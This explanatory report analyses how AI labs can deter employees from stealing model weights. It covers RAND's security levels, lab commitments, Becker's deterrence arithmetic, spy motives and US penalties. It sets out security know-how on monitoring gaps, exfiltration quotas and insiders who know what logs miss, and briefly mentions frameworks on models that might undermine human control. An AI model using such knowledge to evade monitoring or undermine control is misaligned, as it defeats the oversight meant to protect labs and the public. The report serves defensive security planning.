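# Deterring employees from stealing AI model weights when monitoring is imperfect

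## Model weights, insiders, and how deterrence differs from prevention

Model weights are the learned numbers that make up a trained AI model. A developer produces them by running vast amounts of data through thousands of specialised chips, and stores them in a file. Anyone with a copy of that file and enough computing power can run the model. The companies that train the most capable models (the "frontier" labs, among them OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind) therefore mostly keep the weights secret and sell access over the internet, where customers send in text and get text back without receiving the file. Some of a lab's staff must work with the file, though, and one of them may be tempted to copy it for money, a new job, a foreign government or a cause.

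A lab can try to prevent theft of its model weights by making them harder to copy. It can also deter theft by catching and punishing thieves often enough that stealing isn't worth attempting. Economists and criminologists have long studied deterrence, which becomes difficult when a lab checks only some of what its staff do and misses things even in what it checks.

### Why a copy is enough

The American research organisation RAND explained in *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024) that the weights deserve protection ahead of a model's other parts because nearly everything expensive about a model ends up in them. A rival rebuilding them from scratch needs the data, the know-how and the computing time. RAND cites training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. A thief with the weights needs only the model's architecture, which the weights may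 reveal, and the hardware to run it. RAND put the cost of running a model below half a cent per thousand tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one).

Exfiltration means moving the weights out of the lab's control, whether to sell, use, publish or pass them on. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues, 2026) treats it separately from misuse inside the company, because someone who holds the weights outside the lab can train away the safety measures, and the developer can no longer monitor or stop what they do with the model.

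The lab also cannot get stolen weights back. The thief takes a copy, leaving the original in place, and can easily make more. A court can order the thief to hand over a laptop, but it cannot establish that no other copy exists. Punishing the thief therefore repairs very little, and punishment is useful mainly because the prospect of it discourages theft.

Model weights are a single, very large object, which RAND assumed would run to terabytes for frontier models. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) contrasts them with the techniques and design know-how behind a model, which an engineer can give away in a short conversation. Server logs can record a terabyte being transferred but not a conversation, so audits that would catch someone stealing weights may do little against an employee who sells ideas.

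### What an insider starts with

An insider is an employee, contractor or partner with authorised access to a lab's systems or premises. RAND catalogued 38 ways of attacking a lab to get its weights. Many of them, such as cracking passwords or getting past door locks, give an outsider access that an insider already has. An insider also has a legitimate reason to use that access, so behaviour that would look alarming in a stranger looks like ordinary work. The insider may also know where the weights are and who reads the logs.

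Outsiders can also recruit insiders or plant them. RAND lists bribery, extortion and training candidates who then apply for sensitive jobs. A recruiter can hide whom they work for and offer an employee who wants slower AI progress a scheme that would supposedly slow it. Motives vary in the spy cases RAND mentions. Cuba recruited Ana Montes, who worked in US intelligence, through her opposition to US policy in Central America, while Robert Hanssen of the FBI claimed he spied purely for money. RAND's interviewees, who disagreed about much else, generally agreed that insiders were a significant risk, although only two of the 32 specialized in insider threats.

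### Prevention and deterrence

Prevention makes an employee unable to steal the weights, whereas deterrence leaves the theft possible but makes the employee expect to lose by it. A lab that keeps its weights on a machine that can send out data only very slowly is using prevention. If it instead lets researchers handle the file freely, then reads the logs and prosecutes thieves, it is relying on deterrence.

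Monitoring and audits can serve to prevent theft or to deter it. Monitoring continuously records activity, such as which account opened which file and how much data left which machine, and raises alerts. In an audit, somebody deliberately checks the records of one person or system and asks questions. An alert that stops a transfer halfway prevents a theft, while a log that supports a dismissal six months later can only act as a deterrent.

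Prevention has gaps because somebody must be able to copy the weights, if only to set up a new data centre. Many research tools, including popular software for debugging and for studying models' internals, also need full access to the weights. RAND's experts disagreed about how far to cut the number of people with access. Some held that weights can't be secure unless that number falls to the low tens, while others thought such a cut unnecessary or infeasible.

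Deterrence has different gaps from prevention. It works on people who weigh consequences, so it may fail if a recruiter has tricked the employee into thinking the task is legitimate, or is threatening the employee's family with something worse than prison. An employee who plans to be abroad before anyone looks also has less to fear. Because a copy is permanent, a single failure may be enough to lose control of the weights for good.

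Prevention and deterrence each make the other more effective. For example, RAND suggests that a lab might give approved researchers a monthly quota of one gigabyte of output from the machine that holds the weights, on no more than about 50 accounts. At that rate, one researcher would need 1,000 months, or 83 years, to copy out a one-terabyte model. RAND also advises labs to assume that a useful copy is at least ten times smaller than the full file, since compressed weights still perform well. At a tenth of the size, one researcher would need a little over eight years, and fifty acting together would need two months. The quota lengthens a theft from hours to months or years without making it impossible, and each extra month gives an audit another chance to find it.

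In AI security, "deterrence" can also mean one government threatening another. Leaders from industry, government and civil society surveyed for *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) ranked a national strategy to deter foreign states from stealing or sabotaging AI assets as the most important area for work. Deterring an employee depends instead on threats to that person's job, savings and liberty.

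### RAND's five security levels

RAND grades security by the strongest attacker a system can probably stop. Each level includes everything in the levels below it.

| Level | Attackers the system should stop | Measures that bear on insiders |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | A log of who accessed the weights and when |
| SL2 | Professionals making opportunistic, moderate efforts | Weights only on servers; records that nobody can edit |
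| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | No direct read access; caps on access; regular screening |
| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state-sponsored groups | Hardware limits on output; occasional tests of employees' integrity |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | Supervised access for everyone; weights on an isolated network |

RAND leaves insiders out of the threat model at SL2 and calls them one of the biggest risks for a system at that level. The demands on staff begin at SL3, where authorised users work with the weights only through interfaces that make copying hard. At most 100 people may run their own code on the weights behind an output limit, at most 50 may work with the weights directly on an isolated network, and at most 20 may copy them. At least two people must approve any change to sensitive code. Employees with access go through extensive screening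 every six months.

Some of the SL3 measures are plainly meant to deter. RAND wants labs to tell employees that the lab monitors interactions with the weights, "to create deterrence among nonaligned employees", and that it will prosecute tampering aggressively. RAND also wants staff trained to report suspicious behaviour, and cites a US Department of Defense finding that in almost 40 per cent of cases in which an employee was convicted of exfiltration, people had noticed something concerning before the arrest. That figure covers only thieves who were caught, so it can't show how often colleagues notice something concerning about thieves who weren't. Working out whether the threat these measures create outweighs a particular temptation takes a separate calculation.

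SL5 was out of reach when RAND wrote. The 2026 essay *Closing the AI Security Gap* puts the frontier companies at roughly SL3, with some of Anthropic's controls closer to SL4, but gives no measure-by-measure comparison to support the overall grade.

### What the labs commit to

Anthropic has published the most detail, including which insiders its ASL-3 Security Standard does not cover. The standard (ASL stands for "AI Safety Level") applies to models that could significantly help people with basic technical training to make chemical or biological weapons. In May 2025, days before it first released a model under the standard, the company narrowed it. According to Anthropic's change log (2026), the standard had previously excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders", but the revised version excluded all sophisticated insiders and all state-compromised ones.

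Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) defines "sophisticated" broadly, to include any insider who has access, or can request temporary access, to systems that process the weights. Those are the people best placed to steal them. Excluding all of them fits poorly with an SL3 grade, because SL3 is the first level at which RAND expects a system to stop insiders. The LessWrong post *Anthropic is probably not meeting its RSP security* argues that the company falls short even of the narrower standard that leaves these insiders out.

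Anthropic has since rewritten the policy. According to Williams and Freund in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, earlier versions tied each level of capability to safeguards that the company had to have in place. The newer versions separate what Anthropic plans to do itself from what it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force since July, puts its strong language about insiders in the industry recommendations. Once AI can automate AI research, a developer should be able to argue that even malicious employees with the highest access could not get much help towards causing a catastrophe, and the controls should bind the chief executive too. Anthropic states that it cannot commit to those recommendations unilaterally. It plans to keep the ASL-3 protections or better and, at that same threshold, to reach an "eyes on everything" state, in which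 it logs all critical development work and uses AI to search the logs for, among other things, worrying behaviour by insiders.

Anthropic announced in 2024 that it would help prevent theft by ending standing high-privilege access to its model weights. Staff would instead get temporary access, which would require a hardware key, a stated justification and another employee's approval.

OpenAI and Google DeepMind commit to less in public. VentureBeat's *Why Anthropic and OpenAI are obsessed with securing LLM model weights* quotes a 2023 statement in which OpenAI promised to keep investing in "insider threat safeguards" and named Microsoft as the only outside holder of its unreleased weights, so some of the relevant insiders work for Microsoft. OpenAI's current Preparedness Framework, as quoted by Delaney and colleagues, calls for safeguards that are robust to malicious actors "either internal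 or external". It also requires extra security during development for models that reach its "Critical" capability level, though *Closing the AI Security Gap* finds the details vague or missing. The passage that Delaney and colleagues cite from Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework concerns models that might undermine human control, not employees who might steal them. Neither company claims in these statements that it could stop a sophisticated or state-backed insider.

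The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI places a general duty on the companies that sign it to protect against insider threats. Delaney and colleagues recommend that companies report their insider defences to regulators in confidence, because a published account would help a thief. This is sensible, but it means outsiders can't tell whether a lab that keeps quiet has good controls or few.

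### The public record of thefts and leaks

The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), written with guidance from more than 100 experts, found no confirmed and publicly documented theft of model weights as of December 2025. The incidents of 2026 that have become public involved access to models, not theft of their weights. *Closing the AI Security Gap* recounts that in April an unauthorised group used a contractor's access to reach Anthropic's unreleased Mythos Preview model. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that roughly 50,000 people used Anthropic's models through its human-feedback platforms for eleven months without the usual blocking filters. In an earlier case, Google engineer Linwei Ding took the company's confidential files on AI chips and data centres, but he is not known to have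 taken model weights.

Weights have leaked, however. In 2023 Meta shared its LLaMA model with approved researchers, and within about a week somebody had posted the weights publicly online. In January 2024 an employee of one of Mistral's customers leaked a compressed version of a model that Mistral had supplied. In both cases the developer had already handed out copies, and the leaker either held one with permission or got it from someone who did. The leaks are good evidence that weights cannot be recalled, and RAND counts one of them, arguably both, as the irreversible loss of a leading model. But because nobody had to get the file past a lab's internal controls, they are weak evidence of how often an employee would steal weights that the lab keeps to itself.

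A record of zero thefts is also compatible with a fairly high rate of theft. Suppose, for illustration, that ten labs have each held valuable weights for three years, which makes 30 lab-years. If each lab faces the same independent yearly chance *r* of a theft, the chance of seeing none is (1 − *r*)³⁰. That falls to 5 per cent when *r* is about 10 per cent, so by the usual statistical convention the record excludes only rates above about one theft per lab per decade. If only one theft in four ever becomes public, the expression becomes (1 − *r*/4)³⁰, and the highest rate compatible with the record rises to about 38 per cent a year. The one-in-four figure is invented, but many of the national security experts RAND consulted said that the vast majority of the top-level state attacks they knew of had never become public.

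Even if no one had stolen weights, the controls may have stopped people, the threat of punishment may have deterred them, or hardly anyone may have wanted to steal. Each explanation implies a different value for further audits, and a record of zero thefts isn't enough to tell them apart. We also can't use that record to estimate directly the chance of catching a thief, since there are no known thieves to count.

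### A hypothetical lab

Because there is so little data, this example uses invented numbers for a hypothetical lab. The lab gives 200 people access to its weights, twice the maximum RAND would allow at SL3, and each person decides once a year whether to steal the weights.

| Quantity | Meaning | Value at the hypothetical lab |
|---|---|---|
| Gain, *G* | What the theft is worth to the insider, in money or its equivalent | $4 million |
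| Penalty, *F* | Everything the insider loses if the lab or a court imposes a sanction | $12 million |
| Audit rate, *a* | Chance that the lab audits a given person in a year | 0.6 |
| Detection, *d* | Chance that an audit of a thief finds the theft | 0.7 |
| Sanction, *s* | Chance that a sanction follows once an audit has found the theft | 0.8 |

Each audit costs the lab $50,000, and catching a thief is worth $10 million to it.

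The chance of sanction, *p*, is the product of the last three rows, 0.6 × 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.336. If 1,000 such thefts took place, audits would reach 600 of the thieves and find the theft in 420 cases, and 336 thieves would be penalized. The other 664 would keep the gain without penalty. This calculation assumes that thefts are discovered only through audits. If a colleague's tip or the stolen model turning up for sale could also expose a theft, *p* would be higher.

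## Calculating whether a penalty outweighs the gain from theft

An employee who steals a lab's model weights gains *G* but has a probability *p* of suffering a penalty *F*. The threat of the penalty deters theft if the employee expects to do no better by stealing than by staying honest, a requirement economists call an incentive constraint.

The economist Gary Becker first published this calculation in 1968. In *Crime and Punishment*, Becker (1974) assumed that people commit an offence when they expect to gain more from it than from other uses of their time and resources. In his view, criminals have the same basic motives as everyone else but differ in what they stand to gain or lose, which can include satisfaction as well as money. Becker wanted to know how much crime a society should tolerate, given what police and prisons cost. A lab that could permanently lose control of its weights has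 the simpler aim of preventing every theft.

### The condition for deterrence

Suppose that the lab never punishes an innocent person, so honesty has a payoff of zero. Wrongful sanctions would make honesty less attractive. Suppose also that the employee is risk-neutral, so a one-in-three chance of losing $12 million is as bad as losing $4 million for certain.

A thief who keeps the gain even after a sanction has *G* in every case and loses *F* with probability *p*. The theft is worth *G* − *pF* on average, so honesty is at least as good when

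*pF* ≥ *G*, or equivalently *p* ≥ *G*/*F*.

This is Becker's version, because his formula subtracts the punishment from the offender's gain and assumes that a punished offender still keeps the gain. It can be called the kept-gain condition.

If detection also destroys the gain, the thief has *G* only with probability 1 − *p*. The theft is then worth (1 − *p*)*G* − *pF*, and honesty is at least as good when

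*pF* ≥ (1 − *p*)*G*, or equivalently *p* ≥ *G*/(*F* + *G*).

This lost-gain condition is easier to meet, since the thief now stands to lose both *F* and *G*.

*REPLAYAUDIT* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) applies the lost-gain condition to a company that fine-tunes a model for a client and might fake some of the work. If an auditor checks ten of 200 training steps at random and the company has faked one, the chance of catching it is 5 per cent, and the penalty has to exceed 19 times the gain. With ten faked steps, the chance rises to 41 per cent and the penalty has to exceed 1.45 times the gain. These calculations assume the client can enforce the penalty. Xia and colleagues did not test whether the threat would deter anyone.

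Which condition applies to stolen weights depends on when the thief collects the gain. The kept-gain condition applies to a prepaid sale, because the thief still has the money if an audit later finds the theft, unless a court can seize it. It also applies to a public leak, because the leaker wanted the weights to be public and punishment doesn't make them secret again. The lost-gain condition applies when the lab recovers the copy in time, for example from a drive in the thief's flat before the buyer has paid. A lab can rarely prove that no other copy exists, so it should assume that the thief keeps the gain unless it has a specific reason to think otherwise.

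### Working through the hypothetical lab

With a gain of $4 million and a penalty of $12 million, the hypothetical lab needs a *p* of at least 4/12, or 1/3, if a punished thief keeps the gain, and at least 4/16, or 1/4, if the thief loses it. The lab's *p* is 0.336, so it meets both thresholds.

The threat only just meets the kept-gain condition. The expected penalty is 0.336 × $12 million, or $4.032 million, which exceeds the $4 million gain by $32,000. If audits found 69 per cent of thefts instead of 70, *p* would be 0.331 and the threat would no longer be enough. The margin is wider under the lost-gain condition, where the expected gain is only $2.656 million. If a thief takes half the money up front and expects the rest on delivery, the threshold for *p* falls between those for the two conditions, at 4/14, or about 0.29.

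Suppose that only half of detections lead to a sanction, perhaps because the lab prefers a quiet resignation to a public trial. Then *p* falls to 0.6 × 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.21, which is below both thresholds. The expected penalty no longer outweighs the gain from theft, even though the lab audits as many people and finds as many thefts as before.

The lost-gain condition assumes that the thief loses the gain only when a sanction follows. Suppose instead that the lab recovers the copy whenever an audit finds a theft, but punishes the thief only half the time. The thief then loses the gain with probability 0.42 and incurs the penalty with probability 0.21. The expected penalty is $2.52 million and the expected gain is $2.32 million, so the threat narrowly deters theft after all. Where recovery is possible, doing it fast can make up for some reluctance to punish.

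If the gain is large enough, audits alone cannot deter theft. When *G* is $20 million, a thief who keeps the gain comes out ahead even if punishment is certain, because the penalty is only $12 million, so no audit rate deters that person. Deterring a thief who would lose the gain if punished requires a *p* of at least 20/32, or 0.625. Auditing everyone every year would raise *p* only to 0.56, so the lab would also have to detect or punish thefts more reliably.

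### Trading severity for certainty

For a risk-neutral thief who keeps the gain, only the product *pF* matters. The hypothetical lab could halve its audit rate from 0.6 to 0.3 and keep the expected penalty at $4.032 million if it could also double the penalty to $24 million. It would save $3 million by carrying out 60 audits a year instead of 120. Becker noticed that this argument can be extended indefinitely. If catching offenders costs money and raising the penalty doesn't, the cheapest policy is to catch very few offenders and give them enormous penalties.

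In theory, the lab could audit about one person a year and threaten a penalty of $1.2 billion, but no employee has that much to lose. The main practical limit on using larger penalties to make up for fewer audits is that employees' wealth and the law restrict how large the penalty *F* can be.

When detection destroys the gain, halving the detection probability *p* more than doubles the penalty needed. At the lab's present *p* of 0.336, the lost-gain condition requires a penalty of at least $7.9 million. At half that *p*, it requires at least $19.8 million, two and a half times as much. Fewer audits lead to fewer punishments and fewer recovered copies, and the penalty has to make up for both.

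The probability of punishment, *p*, needed to deter theft also depends on the insider's attitude to risk. If the insider's savings, future earnings and liberty are worth $15 million, an unpunished theft raises that to $19 million and a punished one lowers it to $7 million. A cautious insider who values each doubling of wealth equally (logarithmic utility) is deterred when *p* is 0.24. A risk-seeking insider whose satisfaction rises with the square of wealth is deterred only when *p* reaches 0.44. The lab's *p* of 0.336 would therefore easily deter the cautious insider but not the risk-seeking one.

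Becker showed that people who like risk are deterred more by a percentage increase in the chance of conviction, *p*, than by the same percentage increase in the penalty, *F*, and that the reverse holds for people who dislike risk. He cited two studies of seven kinds of felony across American states, in which the chance of conviction usually had the larger effect, and concluded that offenders tend to like risk. His conclusion is a weak guide to well-paid engineers, who may be more cautious than the burglars and car thieves in 1960s crime figures.

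Delay is another reason to favour certainty. A bribe arrives now, but a prison sentence may begin years later. If the insider discounts the future at 10 per cent a year and expects the sanction in two years, the $12 million penalty is worth $9.9 million today. The expected penalty drops to $3.3 million, and the kept-gain condition fails. Even a delay of about a month would use up the lab's margin. Discounting also weakens long sentences, because the added years come last. At 10 per cent, doubling a sentence from five years to ten makes it only about 62 per cent worse for the prisoner.

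Delays in real cases can be far longer. Ben-Ami Kadish, a mechanical engineer, passed classified documents from a US Army arsenal to an Israeli official until 1985. *The Expanding Spectrum of Espionage by Americans, 1947–2015* (Herbig, 2017) reports that the FBI arrested him in 2008 and that a judge fined him $50,000, with no prison time, when he was 85.

### What the insider believes

The *p* in these formulas has to be the insider's own estimate, since the insider makes the decision. Becker's model doesn't assume that offenders know the true odds. An employee who thinks the hypothetical lab audits one person in ten would put *p* at 0.1 × 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.056 and the expected penalty at $672,000, and would therefore steal. The lab would still have a one-in-three chance of punishing the thief, but only after the weights had been stolen.

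A lab that doubles its audits without telling anyone will catch more thieves but deter hardly any more people. Staff may also be right to distrust the official figure, since someone who helped build the logging system may know which transfers it misses. For that person, *d* could be far below 0.7. Even if the 200 employees put *p* at 0.336 on average, some put it lower. With a margin of $32,000, anyone even slightly more sceptical than average has a reason to steal if the gain is $4 million. The lab needs the condition to hold for employees who have both a low estimate of *p* and a high *G*.

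### What research on spies shows about motives

*G* varies even more than beliefs do, because people steal secrets for different reasons. Intelligence officers often summarize the motives with the acronym MICE, which stands for money, ideology, compromise or coercion, and ego. *The Psychology of Espionage* (Charney, 2014) traces the list to the memoir of Stanislav Levchenko, a KGB major who defected to the United States in 1979.

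The best public data come from PERSEREC, a US Defense Department research centre. Herbig's study for the centre covers 209 Americans who committed espionage or related offences, grouped by when they began. The table counts each person once, by sole or main motive.

| Main motive | 1947–1979 | 1980–1989 | 1990–2015 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Money | 30 | 47 | 25 |
| Loyalty to another country or cause | 15 | 13 | 24 |
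| Disgruntlement | 12 | 5 | 10 |
| Wanting to please someone | 5 | 7 | 7 |
| Coercion | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| Thrills or recognition | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Total | 68 | 74 | 67 |

Money and loyalty are almost equally common motives in the most recent group, but the comparison depends on which cases are included. The Washington Times (2008) reported on an earlier edition of the research, in which 17 of the 37 spies since 1990 acted mainly from ideology or allegiance and only ten mainly for money. The 2017 study added newer cases and included offences such as leaks and breaches of export controls. Researchers also had to infer motives from public sources, sometimes from what spies said about themselves after their arrest. The data also exclude spies who were never caught, who may have had different motives or been paid more.

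Of the 67 people who began spying since 1990, 45 had more than one motive, so a lab that counts only the money will often underestimate *G*. An offer of $3 million is less than the hypothetical lab's expected penalty of $4.032 million, but it may be enough for an employee who also values revenge on a manager at $1.5 million. Money can also matter to people because of what they think it shows about them. Aldrich Ames, a CIA officer who became a millionaire by spying, started because he wanted $50,000 to pay debts. He later said that the money mattered because of "what it said about me", namely that he was not a failure.

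None of this research concerns AI labs directly, but it suggests that a lab should consider, for each kind of insider, what a theft would be worth to them and whether the threat of punishment could deter them.

### Employees leaving for another job

For someone changing jobs, *G* is the extra pay they expect for bringing the weights, not counting any raise the rival would offer anyway. If the rival would pay $6 million over four years for the employee's skills alone, and the employee expects $10 million by arriving with the weights, then *G* is $4 million. For a founder, *G* is the increase in the expected value of their stake in the company. Suppose a founder owns 20 per cent of a start-up that will be worth $200 million if it succeeds and nothing if it fails. If the weights raise the chance of success by ten percentage points, *G* is $4 million.

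Linwei Ding's theft from Google fits this pattern. He allegedly began stealing soon after a Chinese AI start-up offered to make him its chief technology officer, according to Axios' *Insider threats are AI developers next hurdle* (2024). Prosecutors said he told potential investors that he could build an AI supercomputer by copying Google's technology, according to Axios' *Ex-Google engineer found guilty of stealing AI secrets for China* (2026). He downloaded the files to his own computer less than two weeks before he resigned.

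Deterrence has a fair chance of working on employees who are changing jobs. Their gain from theft is often a few million dollars, and much of it comes later and depends on their reputation. If the new employer dismisses the thief on learning of the theft, most of the gain is lost, so the lost-gain condition applies, which is easier to meet. The thief keeps the gain if the new employer is abroad and welcomes the stolen weights. The penalty is also smaller for employees who have already decided to resign, because the threat of dismissal means little to them.

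Labs encounter this problem often enough to estimate it from their own experience. An October 2026 Wall Street Journal report, carried by Mint, describes litigation between OpenAI and Apple over claims that poached employees took confidential files, and a similar suit by xAI against an engineer who went to OpenAI. A lab that knows what rivals offer its staff, and how much of each offer is in shares, can estimate a rough range for *G* before a theft occurs.

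### Employees who take bribes

For a bribed employee, *G* is the payment plus any other benefits, such as a new home abroad, weighted by the chance that the buyer delivers. Past payments give a low estimate. Among the 50 people in Herbig's most recent group for whom she had payment data, 34 received nothing, 13 received less than $100,000 and three received between $100,000 and $1 million. Some of the unpaid had never asked for money, and the authorities had stopped others before they could deliver. Mint reports that a former Twitter employee who passed users' private information to Saudi Arabia received hundreds of thousands of dollars and was sentenced to 42 months in prison.

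Frontier model weights could be worth much more than that. One way to bound the price is by what the buyer would otherwise have to spend. RAND's figure for training GPT-4, a 2023 model, was $78 million, so a buyer able to train such a model could offer a tenth of that, $7.8 million, and still save about $70 million. A buyer who couldn't get the chips to train one might pay more.

Asking prices are another guide to *G*. Trud's *Сексуален шпионаж*, a Bulgarian account of an investigation by The Times of London, describes a former employee of a Canadian manufacturer that Tesla had bought. In 2023 he tried to sell stolen battery secrets for $15 million at a trade conference in Las Vegas. The buyers were undercover agents, and he received a 24-month sentence. No real buyer agreed to pay $15 million, but insiders decide based on what they hope to get, so for deterrence the asking price may be a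 better guide than the sums spies have received.

The next table gives the lowest audit rate, rounded up, at which the hypothetical lab would deter thefts with gains of different sizes. It leaves the penalty and the chances of detection and sanction unchanged.

| Gain | Basis | Audit rate if the thief keeps the gain | Audit rate if detection destroys it |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0.5 million | Roughly the scale of the Twitter bribe | 0.08 | 0.08 |
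| $4 million | The hypothetical insider | 0.60 | 0.45 |
| $7.8 million | A tenth of GPT-4's training cost | None | 0.71 |
| $15 million | Asking price for the battery secrets | None | 1.00 |
| $20 million | The larger gain worked through above | None | None |

The threat of punishment sets a minimum price for the buyer. At the hypothetical lab, a buyer who pays in advance has to offer a little over $4.032 million. Auditing everyone every year would raise that to $6.72 million. Either sum might deter a small competitor, but a government or a very large company could easily pay it, and the buyer needs only one of the 200 employees to accept. To deter rich buyers, the lab has to make the theft itself difficult or make the deal look unsafe. Undercover operations like the one in Las Vegas make deals look unsafe, because an insider who suspects that the buyer works for the FBI will expect a smaller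 gain and a higher *p*.

Recruiters also tend not to present the choice so starkly. Mondaq's *FBI Warns Of Evolving Tactics In Trade Secret Theft And Economic Espionage* summarises an FBI official's description of online consultancies, fronted by AI-generated personas, that first pay for harmless research papers and later ask for company secrets. TechSpot's *Seduction is the new spyware* quotes James Mulvenon, an investment-risk consultant, on the "enormous number" of sophisticated LinkedIn requests he gets from what look like young Chinese women. Key4biz's *Le trappole sessuali nella Silicon Valley sono un problema anche per Google*, which relays a New York Times investigation, describes a woman who befriended a Google AI engineer at a New York gym and turned up near his hotel the next day. He reported her, and Google's security team told him she was very probably a spy.

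The slow approach has been used for decades. James Fondren, a retired US Air Force officer, began writing opinion papers for a friend's Chinese contact in the late 1990s, at $800 to $1,500 each. He later took a Pentagon job with a Top Secret clearance and kept writing, using classified material. Herbig reports that he produced 30 papers, which would have earned him at most $45,000 at those rates. A court sentenced him to three years in prison.

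Stealing in small steps weakens the incentive constraint, an effect the single-decision model doesn't capture. Suppose an employee has already sold one restricted document and believes this creates a 0.336 probability of losing $12 million. If selling the weights as well would raise neither the penalty nor the chance of a sanction, the second theft adds no expected penalty. A lab can restore some of the deterrent by punishing small breaches less than large ones and by being lenient with people who come forward early.

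### Employees under coercion

For a coerced employee, *G* is the harm avoided by obeying, such as the exposure of an affair or violence against a parent. A lab can estimate *G* by asking what people would pay to prevent that harm. To prevent a threat to their child's life, people would pay everything they have, which puts *G* above any possible *F*. More audits won't help, because the employee already expects to suffer and is choosing the smaller loss.

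Coercion is rare in the American record. Herbig found it was the main motive in five of the 209 cases, and all five began before 1980. That may understate the risk for AI labs, because her data cover American citizens, while Mint notes that OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google employ large numbers of foreign nationals. The 2024 Axios report mentions employees whose authoritarian home countries pressure them into spying. Key4biz also describes the October 2026 arrest of a man accused by American authorities of following and intimidating an employee of the software company Palantir at Russia's direction. The case suggests that foreign governments will threaten technology workers in the United States, although the alleged aim was to punish Palantir for supporting Ukraine, not to coerce the employee into theft.

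The lab can still reduce *G* by making refusal less harmful to the employee. An employee who knows that the lab won't dismiss anyone for admitting to a compromising secret has less to fear from a blackmailer. Helping to move relatives to safety would reduce *G* more, where possible. For the remaining cases, the lab needs to prevent the theft itself, for example by requiring two people to approve any copying of the weights. A recruiter would then have to coerce both, and an employee could truthfully say that the demand is impossible to meet alone.

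### Ideological leakers

An ideological leaker wants the weights to reach the public, a foreign government or a movement, and values that outcome for its own sake. Becker's formula can include this value because it counts psychological income as well as money, but financial records don't show how large it is. A person's past sacrifices give a lower bound. An employee who gave up $3 million in shares to leave a company on principle values that principle at $3 million or more. So does an activist who knowingly accepts a prison term they would otherwise pay $3 million to avoid.

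Such values can be very large. Walter Kendall Myers and his wife Gwendolyn spied for Cuba for three decades because they were committed to its revolution, and took no money. They were among 24 people in Herbig's data who acted from ideology or divided loyalties and did not seek payment. We can't tell from her data how many people with equally strong views stayed honest because they feared prison, so these cases don't prove that ideologues ignore punishment. But they do show that finding no buyer or suspicious bank deposit doesn't rule out theft.

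A public leak is harder to deter because the kept-gain condition applies, and harder still if the leaker sees punishment as martyrdom and so puts a lower value on *F*. If such a person values publication at more than $12 million, the hypothetical lab cannot deter them and has to rely on restricting who can copy the file. It may also be able to lower *G* by argument. An employee who wants slower AI progress may reconsider if they see that a leak would give a powerful model to less careful developers, and one who wants to expose wrongdoing has less need to leak if a regulator will listen.

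### Careless and deceived employees

A careless employee hasn't decided to steal, so there is no gain from theft for a penalty to outweigh. Participants in the study by Brass-Gershovich and colleagues saw staff who let information slip in casual conversation or at conferences as a major risk that technical controls alone can't remove, but they were discussing leaks of research ideas. The nearest equivalent for weights is an engineer who copies them to an unapproved machine because the approved one is slow.

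That engineer does weigh costs and benefits, but the gain is the time saved. If the shortcut saves a day's work worth $5,000, then at a *p* of 0.336 a penalty of $15,000, such as a lost bonus, is enough under the kept-gain condition. Small penalties can therefore work well against deliberate shortcuts if staff know the rule and expect the lab to enforce it. Penalties can reduce mistakes, such as setting the wrong permissions on a storage folder, only by encouraging people to take more care. A system that blocks the transfer by default is more dependable against mistakes.

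The calculation also fails for deceived employees, who do not know whom they are helping. Gregg Bergersen, a Pentagon weapons analyst, gave military secrets to Fondren's friend believing that they were going to Taiwan, but they went to China. He knew that he was breaking the law, and said on a hidden FBI recording that he would go to jail if anyone found out. An engineer who writes papers for a fake consultancy may not even know that this is illegal, and so may put *p* at zero. Training can help by teaching staff to recognise an approach. Mint reports that OpenAI's sessions include a scenario in which a stranger brings a child to a San Francisco playground and asks an employee there about work.

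## Working out what the penalty is worth in practice

The hypothetical lab deters theft by a margin of only $32,000, so theft becomes profitable if the lab has overestimated the penalty *F* even slightly. Criminal punishment is only part of that penalty, and judges usually impose sentences far shorter than the legal maximum.

### Adding up the losses

A lab can estimate *F* by pricing each thing a punished employee would lose. At an AI company the largest item may be unvested stock, which is shares the company has promised but will hand over only if the employee stays until a set date. This breakdown of the $12 million is invented, like the lab's other figures.

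| Loss | Basis for the estimate | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Unvested stock | Shares the employee would have received by staying | $8.0 million |
| Career | $400,000 less pay a year for ten years, discounted at 10 per cent | $2.5 million |
| Prison | One year, including lost pay and the value of liberty | $1.0 million |
| Fine, restitution, damages and legal fees | What a court orders and can collect | $0.5 million |
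| Total | | $12.0 million |

Prison is the hardest part of the penalty to put a dollar value on, because the value depends on how much the employee would pay to avoid it. A parent of young children might pay far more than $1 million. The other parts of the penalty also vary from person to person. Someone close to retirement has little career left to lose, and a foreign national may lose the right to live in the country.

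The lab should count only losses that the theft would cause. An employee who is about to resign gives up unvested stock anyway, so cancelling it doesn't punish them. *F* also depends on which penalties the lab pursues. If it cancels the stock but lets the thief leave quietly, as a company that fears publicity may prefer, *F* is only $8 million. The kept-gain condition then requires at least a 1/2 chance of sanction, but the lab's chance is 0.336.

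### What US law allows

Two sections of the Economic Espionage Act of 1996 cover most thefts of this kind. Section 1832 of Title 18 of the US Code covers theft of trade secrets, and section 1831 covers economic espionage, which is theft by someone who intends or knows that it will benefit a foreign government. The Congressional Research Service's *Stealing Trade Secrets and Economic Espionage* (2024) lists the maximum penalties an individual faces for each offence charged.

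| | Theft of trade secrets (section 1832) | Economic espionage (section 1831) |
|---|---|---|
| Longest prison term | 10 years | 15 years |
| Largest fine | $250,000, or twice the gain or loss if that is more | $5 million, or twice the gain or loss if that is more |
| Beneficiary | Anyone other than the owner | A foreign government, or a body or agent acting for it |
| Kind of benefit | Economic | Economic, strategic, tactical or reputational |

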